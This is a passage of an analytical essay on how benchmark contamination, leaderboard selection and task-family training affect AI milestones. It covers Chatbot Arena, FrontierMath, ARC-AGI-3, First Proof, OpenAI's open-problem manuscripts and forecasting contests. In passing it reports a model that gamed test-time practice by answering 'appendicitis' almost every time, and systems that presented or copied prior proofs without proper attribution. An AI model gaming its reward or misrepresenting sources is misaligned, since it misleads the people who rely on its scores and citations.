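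An organizer can remove the inflation by retesting the winning version on fresh questions, where its expected score is back at 50%, or by counting only the first submission. Hiding the questions more carefully does not help, because the developer only needs the scores.

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, has no fixed list of questions to leak. Visitors type their own requests, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and choose which to publish. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta (43 including the site's separate ranking for images), which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from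 academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit of a second attempt, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, and a company could have kept the higher-rated copy. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from submitting many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that submitting several variants and keeping the best one helps, though it can't show how much Meta gained.

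Private testing also gave companies more of the visitors' requests, since a company that runs its own model receives every request the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. They also raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

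Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models the site ranks, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed visitors one of those models less often than competing models. Still, the experiment with identical copies doesn't require trusting anyone's account of the site's policies. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, for example three. A milestone could adopt both rules.

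### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath's problems from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its main funder. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Epoch replied there that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and that the two organizations had verbally agreed that OpenAI would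 not use them for training.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions.

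An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the problems to guide the development of o3. No one could independently check this at the time. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

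Scores also depended on who ran the model. OpenAI's announcement of the smaller o3-mini gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's run gave 11%. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's staff wrote that they didn't know what the higher scores meant, and suggested that extra computing power, tools or a special harness might explain them.

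Epoch later compared how OpenAI's models did on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with how they did on those Epoch held back. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch's other result posts give them for the models before and after it.

| Model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
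| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the third column. On Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. This is good evidence against wholesale memorization but weaker evidence against a modest advantage, because the held-back Tier 4 problems were probably easier, which could hide such an advantage, and because all three Tier 4 results come from the same 48 problems. On Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point gap is in the direction that training on the solutions would produce. But OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 of those problems, and with so few, a gap would need to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

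The holdout also became less secret with use. For instance, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so even the questions it had kept from OpenAI passed through OpenAI's computers, though the solutions did not.

By September 2026 the dispute had lost most of its importance for Tier 4. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the current version, so the model missed at most one of the problems that Epoch had held back. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, and Anthropic never had OpenAI's access to the problems. Advance access can't explain these results, although it was a reasonable worry about a score of 25% in 2024.

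### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't find mistakes in questions that they aren't allowed to read. In May 2026, a year and a half after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Every score in the table above comes from the faulty version. If a third of the expected answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67% and missed a milestone set at 90%.

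Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. Mathematicians might have found the errors much sooner if they had been able to read the rest, but then developers could have trained on them. (A wrong answer key does have one use. A model that reproduces a strange wrong answer has probably seen the key.)

Outsiders must also trust whoever holds the questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies that run private tests may also sell to the developers they test. They expect a subtler bias when the same experts write the training data a company sells and judge models for it, because the experts will tend to prefer models trained on their data. Scale AI has the first kind of conflict, but that conflict can't easily explain the GSM1k results, because the test compares each model with itself and a program marks the numerical answers.

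The organizer could let auditors who promise confidentiality read the questions and check the marking. This would have been worth doing for FrontierMath before anyone relied on its scores. But the organizer has to be free to allow it, and Epoch's contract gave that decision to OpenAI, whose models were being tested.

Having several independent institutes hold secret tests would reduce the need to trust any one of them. Three institutes could each write a test to the same specification, and a developer with access to one test would stand out by doing much better on it than on the other two. Making the tests equally hard would be difficult. Scale AI discarded more than 40% of its draft questions to match the difficulty of a school arithmetic test, and matching research problems would be much harder.

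Delayed release seems the best approach when a milestone needs only a single verdict. The organizer keeps the questions secret until the test is over and then publishes everything. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten unpublished problems to five systems between October 2 and 5, 2026. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions on October 8 and 9. On October 14 the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs. Anyone could then look for errors in the questions or dispute a grade. But each round uses up its problems, so scores from different rounds are comparable only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. With only ten problems, one lucky solution also moves the score by 10 points.

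Some tests can do without a secret answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof that the proof-checking software Lean can verify. Everyone can read the questions, and no answers exist to leak. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the conjectures, and the other four systems tested resolved none. With this design, nobody has to trust the organizer's marking, but it works only where software can check an answer that nobody knows in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that it doesn't solve contamination, because much of what a solution needs may already be in the literature, and therefore in the training data.

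## What counts as a new family of tasks for a model trained on almost everything?

A private test set can lose most of its value without leaking a single question, because developers can train a model on so many similar tasks that the secret ones contain little that is new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for ARC Prize's first two benchmarks:

1. The developer asks a model to generate more puzzles like the public ones.
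2. The model tries to solve them.
3. Software checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, then starts again with the improved model.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles follow the same pattern as the public ones, almost every private puzzle will resemble something the model has practiced on, so the model will have little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that such training has already inflated scores on both benchmarks, but concedes in *ARC Prize 2025* that it can't say by how much.

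Whether the loop works depends partly on how many types of puzzle there are. Suppose every puzzle applies three operations in a row, each from a list of 50, such as "rotate the grid" or "recolor the largest shape". There are 50³ = 125,000 types of puzzle, so a million random practice puzzles would cover each type eight times on average and miss only about 0.03% of the types. With five operations in a row, there are 50⁵ = 312.5 million types, and a million puzzles would cover about 0.3% of them. But a model that practiced on three-step puzzles might still solve five-step ones by combining operations it has learned, and it is hard to tell whether that success would come from preparation or general ability.

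### What practice on the same kind of task is worth

The experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which newer models lost their lead in school mathematics once every model had the same practice, separates training on a test's questions from training on its kind of question. The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. To compare models of such different sizes, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

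$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *c*ₑ is the point where models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score, on average, than older models with the same amount of computation.

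| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), usual format | 0.1 | |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), usual format | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

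None of the leads in the last column is statistically significant. The researchers also removed MMLU's multiple-choice format and scored each model by which answer it rated most likely to follow the question. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, even though no model was given extra practice. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. A shared format can therefore be enough to define a task family, and a designer who writes questions on new subjects in a familiar format may still be testing the same family.

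Later experiments suggest that practice on a family of tasks can raise a model's score about as much as training on the test questions themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small model, one on a benchmark's official practice questions and the other on its test questions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model scored 68.8% before this training, and both copies scored 74.0% after it. On GSM8K, the score rose from 88.4% to 91.7% with the practice questions and 91.9% with the test questions.

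The result depends on the training method. The copy trained on the MATH test still got a quarter of it wrong, so it hadn't memorized the answers. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on solutions, it scored 64.2% after training on the test questions and 42.0% after training on practice questions with worked reasoning, both below the original model's score. Keeping a test secret still helps against developers who train a model to copy solutions, but it does little against reinforcement learning on similar questions.

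*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a mathematics model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel let every model practice briefly on the benchmark questions without the answers, the lead almost vanished. They conclude that the original model could already reason about as well as most of the fine-tuned versions and was merely unfamiliar with the task. But the practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may instead have taught the model to reason. A version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so some training does add more than familiarity.

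Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend giving every model the same practice by comparing it to altitude training, which helped runners at the 1968 Mexico City Olympics and which the organizers allowed for everyone. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) argue mathematically for the same policy in *Leaderboard Incentives*. They model a competition in which each developer can devote resources to raising its score on one benchmark. Under the usual rules, no stable outcome exists, because some developer can always do better by changing how much it devotes. If the organizer gives every model the same tuning before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

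The choice of practice material could decide whether a model passes a milestone with a fixed pass mark. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

### Training tasks for sale

Developers can also buy practice material. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies that sell reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, where a model attempts tasks and software grades the results.

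Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this market, found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Many of the programming tasks have the same form as those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Sellers can supply the same environment to several AI companies, and exclusive access costs four to five times as much. An environment can also serve as a test, but an employee of one seller estimated that requests for training environments outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

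Most of this is ordinary product development, since customers want software that can file expense reports. But a milestone designer can't assume an office task is unfamiliar just because no public benchmark contains it. An AI company may have bought hundreds of tasks like it.

The usual checks for contamination can show that nobody copied a test question, but not that the test belongs to a new family of tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. That check wasn't meant to show that the tests belonged to a new family, because the training aimed to make models better at the kind of work that some of the benchmarks test.

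### Holding back a whole family

Psychologists who test animals face a similar problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which presents AI tests modeled on animal experiments, explains that these psychologists have to consider a species' evolution, an animal's earlier training and its familiarity with the apparatus before interpreting a success. One partial remedy is to give many different tests and look at the pattern of results across them. *The Animal-AI Environment* also separated the practice arena from the tests, so researchers had to design their own training and a score reflected both the algorithm and that training.

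*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and makes the private games different in kind from the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap with the public set. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. Every game must have several mechanics of its own and must not resemble existing video games. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", which a model could know from its training text.

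The foundation never includes scores from the public games in its official ranking. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It tries to discount direct targeting, which includes training on large numbers of artificial lookalikes and writing general advice about the format into a harness.

This design weakens the loop described at the start of this section but doesn't stop it. Every game uses a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colors and a handful of controls, so developers can still generate lookalikes and guess at mechanics they haven't seen. The design also makes the results harder to interpret, because the private games are deliberately more difficult as well as less familiar. A model may score lower on them only because they are harder.

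### Testing whether two games are really different

New games must also differ from the foundation's earlier ones. In practice, the foundation tests this by comparing the lengths of computer programs. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end, the games are probably too similar. A single program can be shorter because it has to contain the parts common to both solutions only once.

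In a hypothetical set of four games, each game takes an 800-line program to solve. In the first, the player pushes blocks onto switches. The second changes only the colors. The third adds gravity to the first, so unsupported blocks fall. The fourth is about copying patterns, and its program shares only the code for reading the screen and planning moves with the first game's program. Separate programs for any two of the games always total 1,600 lines.

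| Original game paired with | Lines in common | One program for both | Saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolored version | 800 | 800 | 50% | Too similar |
| Version with gravity | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% | Different enough |
| Pattern-copying game | 200 | 1,400 | 12.5% | Different enough |

The version with gravity passes, although it has three-quarters of its solution in common with the original, because the threshold is very lenient. Any program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, the saving can reach 50% only when a single program solves both games without one extra line. Real programs usually contain some waste, so the test may reject a few pairs that are less alike, but it mainly rejects near-duplicates. A designer who wanted to reject the version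 with gravity could lower the threshold to 25%, which would reject any pair of equal-length solutions with at least half their code in common.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand families of puzzle games, and the milestone tests it on a new family with no examples in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* would still discount the result if the developer had built the thousand families to resemble the test. Its rule would be harder to apply if the developer had built them to teach planning in general, even though the model might be the same. Intentions are difficult to check, so it seems better to ask how much of the new solution comes from the earlier families.

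A tester who can't see the training data can approach this question by making the tasks steadily stranger or harder and reporting the results of each step separately. Chen and colleagues show that an average score can hide differences between models. They trained five copies of a model, each on mathematics problems of one difficulty level. The copies trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, yet their average scores across all the levels were nearly identical.

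A new game can also consist entirely of familiar mechanics. For example, an 800-line solution might take 400 lines from the block-pushing game and 400 from an unrelated maze game. Pairing it with either one saves only 25%, so it passes the foundation's test, but a player who has mastered both games may have little left to learn. Comparing the new game with the whole collection at once would reveal this. The tester would count the lines that must be added to a program that solves all the earlier games before it can solve the new one too. That number would be near zero if the game merely alternates between blocks and mazes, and larger if the mechanics interact, for example if pushing a block changes the walls of the maze. A game whose mechanics interact should count as new, since most new problems people meet are also combinations of things they know.

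The third case is a model that devises its own practice during the test. The models in Wang and Heckel's experiment did something close to this. Each model answered a question 32 times, and the training process rewarded the attempts that matched its most common answer. The researchers also let models practice on only half of a 500-question benchmark. These models did about equally well on both halves, so they had learned something about the family and not just about particular questions.

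Such practice can go badly wrong. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, one small model that started with no worked cases learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. It did much better after training on one case with a known answer.

Practice during the test should count as ability if the model chose it and had no help beyond what the rules give every entrant. A person who sketches a simpler version of a problem and solves that first is doing the same thing. If engineers wrote the practice routine for this benchmark, as Wang and Heckel did, it should count as part of the harness. The rules should also specify whether the model may practice on all the questions together, because that gives it a sample of the family that a person who sees the questions one at a time wouldn't have.

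### Does enough breadth amount to generality?

If training on a thousand families of tasks lets a model solve the next one, it may seem perverse to count that training against it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Barber and Denain quote, wrote that models trained on many kinds of checkable task "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". On this view, broad training is how a machine becomes general, and a milestone that forbids it rules out the most likely route to success.

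Some evidence supports this view. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) found that skills learned in a simulated workplace carried over to other tasks, and suggests that the variety and realism of the tasks helped. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Without extra practice, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When every model first trained on each benchmark's own practice questions, this rose to about 88%, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. So models seem to differ in something general, which unequal practice partly hides. But this factor reflects how well a model does after as many as 50,000 practice questions, and a model could score well on it and still fail at a task that has no practice questions.

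*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view. It argues that reasoning models are reliable only in fields that their training data cover well and where software can check the answers. It says these models still depend on task-specific training, but now learn chains of reasoning for each field, whereas earlier models learned the answers. If so, a broad model would have a long list of separate skills. Chen and colleagues also found that models with high benchmark scores struggled when the problems were less like the training data or when the researchers altered the problems' premises. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities than some other tasks do.

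The paper's claim that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field is too strong, since a doctor reasons better about symptoms than about engine noise. But most people can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, and a milestone for general ability should test for something like that.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much training the next family will need. Suppose the first hundred families took 10,000 practice tasks each. If the next hundred take 1,000 each and the hundred after that take 10, training on many families is making the model better at learning new ones. If every new family still takes 10,000 tasks, the model is only accumulating separate skills, at a cost of $2 million to $20 million per family at the prices Barber and Denain report. The growing market for environments suggests that the cost hasn't fallen to zero. But Barber and Denain's interviewees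 wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, since it can't learn from tasks it always fails. Some of the spending may therefore go toward making models reliable at things they can already sometimes do.

Companies could measure this cost, but outsiders mostly can't. They can instead apply Chollet's proposed test, which says artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Models were still not broad enough by that standard in March 2026, when the best of them scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's new games. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score six months later could reflect better general ability, a better test set-up or practice on similar games. The earliest scores on a new family are easier to interpret, because developers have had the least time to prepare for it.

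## Can problems newer than the model replace a ban on prior training?

If nobody knew the answer to a question when a model's training ended, the answer can't have been in the training data. Outsiders can confirm this without inspecting the data, because they need only the date the developers last changed the weights and the date someone first knew the answer.

A milestone should count a problem as newer than the model only if it appeared after the developer froze the weights. The published training cut-off can be too early, because it usually means the last day from which the developer collected web text, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may use newer material.

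Using new problems rules out only the first of the four levels of preparation, in which the system has seen the test items. New problems are therefore a good substitute for a secret test set, but a poor substitute for a ban on training for the task. They come closer to replacing the ban when solving them requires an idea that nobody has had, because practice on similar problems then helps less.

### New exams

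The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for students under 20, sets six new problems each July, worth seven points each. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 out of 42, which only 26 of the 630 contestants beat. That was enough for a gold medal, a milestone that had already been the subject of a well-known wager. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students do, without the internet or other tools, and three former medalists graded its proofs.

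Google DeepMind announced that it had prepared its model with extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general tips on olympiad problems in the model's instructions. OpenAI's researchers said that they had not built an olympiad model and had used only general-purpose techniques.

Google's result therefore shows what a model can do after practice on the task family and with some advice from people who know the contest. OpenAI's result would show more, but the model was an unreleased experiment, so no outsider could check the claim. Also, "general-purpose" describes a training method, and a general-purpose method can still be used to train on olympiad problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI tried the olympiad after seeing how the model did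 on related tasks.

Google had entered officially, and Dawn quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its score. OpenAI had not entered, so it could have kept quiet about a bad result. That option matters a good deal when there are only six problems. If ten companies each test a model that has a 60% chance of solving any one problem, each company has a 23% chance of solving at least five, and the chance that at least one can announce a gold-level score is 93%. An organizer can prevent this by registering entrants beforehand and publishing every result.

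None of the models that reached gold level in 2025 solved the sixth problem, which is typically the hardest. At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, several systems got full marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Having seen the questions before can't explain the improvement, but practice might, because more than sixty years of olympiad problems are public and developers had another year to train on them.

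Predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) give a rough idea of how little a perfect score implied about other abilities. In January the blog's author gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest 2026 olympiad problem by the end of the year, and the same chance of organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. By mid-August AI had solved the problem, but the author knew of no documented case of AI organizing such a party. Perhaps nobody had bothered to build the software for it. Still, the author was sure that no AI had organized a typical wedding for 100 guests, which customers would pay for.

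Contests come once a year, but some benchmarks draw new questions more often. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RealMath, which automatically collects results from papers posted after a model's training cut-off and turns them into questions with short answers that software can grade. This takes little work, but a result in a new paper may have appeared in a talk or a thesis years earlier. Each newer model also needs newer questions, so two models with different cut-offs face different tests unless the organizer runs both on the latest batch.

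### Unpublished research problems

*First Proof* launched the First Proof project. The project's October 2026 round is the example of delayed release above. The organizers wanted questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. Each contributor had a proof of about five pages or less and had kept it off the internet. In February 2026 the organizers published ten such questions with encrypted answers, which they released about a week later.

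AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. But the participants ran the systems themselves, and the organizers sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the mathematicians running them had done.

The organizers' own trials with public models showed a problem that better supervision can't fix, which is that a proof can be new when most of its ideas are old:

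- Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage. A model found the note and cited it as if it were a detailed proof.
- Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. A model solved it, though partly by a different argument from his.
- Tamara Kolda received a better solution than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in a 2016 preprint.

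For the second round, in June, the organizers screened candidate problems by giving them to leading models under terms that barred the companies from keeping the data. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they dropped two problems. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result, and a search had found a paper from which the answer to the other quickly followed. The organizers also ran every test themselves, used only publicly available models, and allowed no human help once a system had started.

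One problem stayed in even though the literature contained a closely related result. Richard Schwartz had recently proved a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. His problem asked for a similar result about a different kind of map, and he phrased it so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work on it for years.

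Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof. One followed parts of his paper line by line, including the diagram labels, without citing it. He estimates that this puts the systems near the level of a good graduate student who has the right paper. An observer who knew only that the problem was unpublished might have credited them with several years of original work.

Another problem in the same round, about a heat equation with random noise, is better evidence of originality because one system solved it with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

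Requiring proper citations would help a designer tell these cases apart, since referees could then see what a solution had borrowed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scored attribution separately from correctness, and the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra. Anyone using such a test as a milestone would still need experts to look for the missing sources.

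Requiring problems newer than the model also doesn't restrict harnesses. An academic team built ProofCouncil, a harness that lets several models work on a proof together. In June it relied mainly on ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also entered with only a prompt. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports the June scores as ranges because some solutions were on the border between minor and major errors.

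| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that at least one system solved | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7, for about $3,200 | 9, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model with a prompt | 4 or 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |

In both rounds, the harness raised the score by about two problems. Teams that entered in October could also study the problems, solutions and referees' reports from June, so they knew what sort of test to expect. Better models are the most likely reason for most of the rise, since OpenAI's entry improved without a harness, but ten problems are too few to rule out that the October set was easier.

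### Problems that nobody had solved

First Proof used problems that its authors had already solved. An open problem has no existing solution that could leak. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. The company said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

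OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to the summary in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day of their release. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

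The most useful number for judging the release is how many problems the model tried. OpenAI said about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That allows a simple calculation:

- some progress: 372 / 4,000 = 9.3%
- full solution: 0.63 × 372 / 4,000 = 5.9%

A success could mean very little without the number of problems attempted, here 4,000. A much weaker system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem would solve four of the 4,000 on average, and would have a 98% chance of solving at least one. A milestone that requires only that "an AI solves an open problem" is therefore weak if the developer can make thousands of attempts and publish the best one. A 6% success rate on problems that specialists had left open is far stronger evidence.

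Outsiders still can't check most of how OpenAI got its results. Leech and colleagues point out that the company published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. One of the most important results, about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computation. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The rate may have fallen to 9% because the company chose different problems or used much smaller teams of agents than before, and either explanation would show how much such a rate depends on the conditions.

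The zeta function manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This reliance on old ideas shouldn't count against it, because every specialist in the field had access to both methods and nobody had combined them. For Schwartz's problem, by contrast, a single paper contained nearly the whole argument.

Open problems therefore come closest to replacing a ban on prior training, but solving one, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, is still weak evidence of ability outside mathematics.

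### Questions about the future

The answers to questions about next month don't exist yet, so even the people who write the questions can't leak them. Schoenegger and Park (2023) argued in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* that this makes forecasting tournaments an ideal test of general reasoning. They entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus that ran from July to October 2023. One question was whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon.

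They analyzed the 23 yes-or-no questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. GPT-4 scored 0.20, which was not significantly better than answering 50% every time. The median forecast of the human crowd scored 0.07.

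Schoenegger and Park suggest that models may do well on exams partly by remembering answers, and that they could not do this when forecasting. That may be right, but GPT-4 also had only its training and the background text that came with each question, while the human forecasters could follow the news. Any test newer than the model puts it at this disadvantage when the answers depend on recent facts.

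Giving the model a search engine fixes the drawback but also lets it find other people's forecasts. Some of GPT-4's prompts already included the crowd's median, although it did not do significantly better on those questions. A program that copied the median would have scored 0.07, far better than GPT-4. The rules for a forecasting milestone should therefore either keep the crowd's forecast from the system or require the system to beat it.

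Metaculus now holds regular contests for forecasting bots. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions in spring 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of top bots against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

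| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily account for it (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark, where the human forecasters have outstanding records. No developer can have trained a model on the outcomes, so the improvement since 2025 is real progress at forecasting.

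It is less certain whether the best bots now equal the best people. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bot team contained the top ten of 274 bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the bot team was the top ten on the final leaderboard. Choosing a team by final ranking rewards luck, just as picking the best of many model versions does. Choosing it from the previous season's results would avoid this.

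Entrants in these contests normally use purpose-built harnesses. After the fall 2025 round, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the harness makes a much larger difference. A milestone meant to measure the model itself would therefore need every entrant to use the same simple harness.

A forecasting milestone also can't use a fixed pass mark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The milestone has to compare the AI with a specified human group that answers the same questions at the same time, and somebody has to pay that group every season.

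### A model that stops in 1911

Waiting for new problems to appear takes months. A developer could instead train a model only on old text and then ask it for discoveries that people have made since. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The developers would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, and any physics department could grade the answer.

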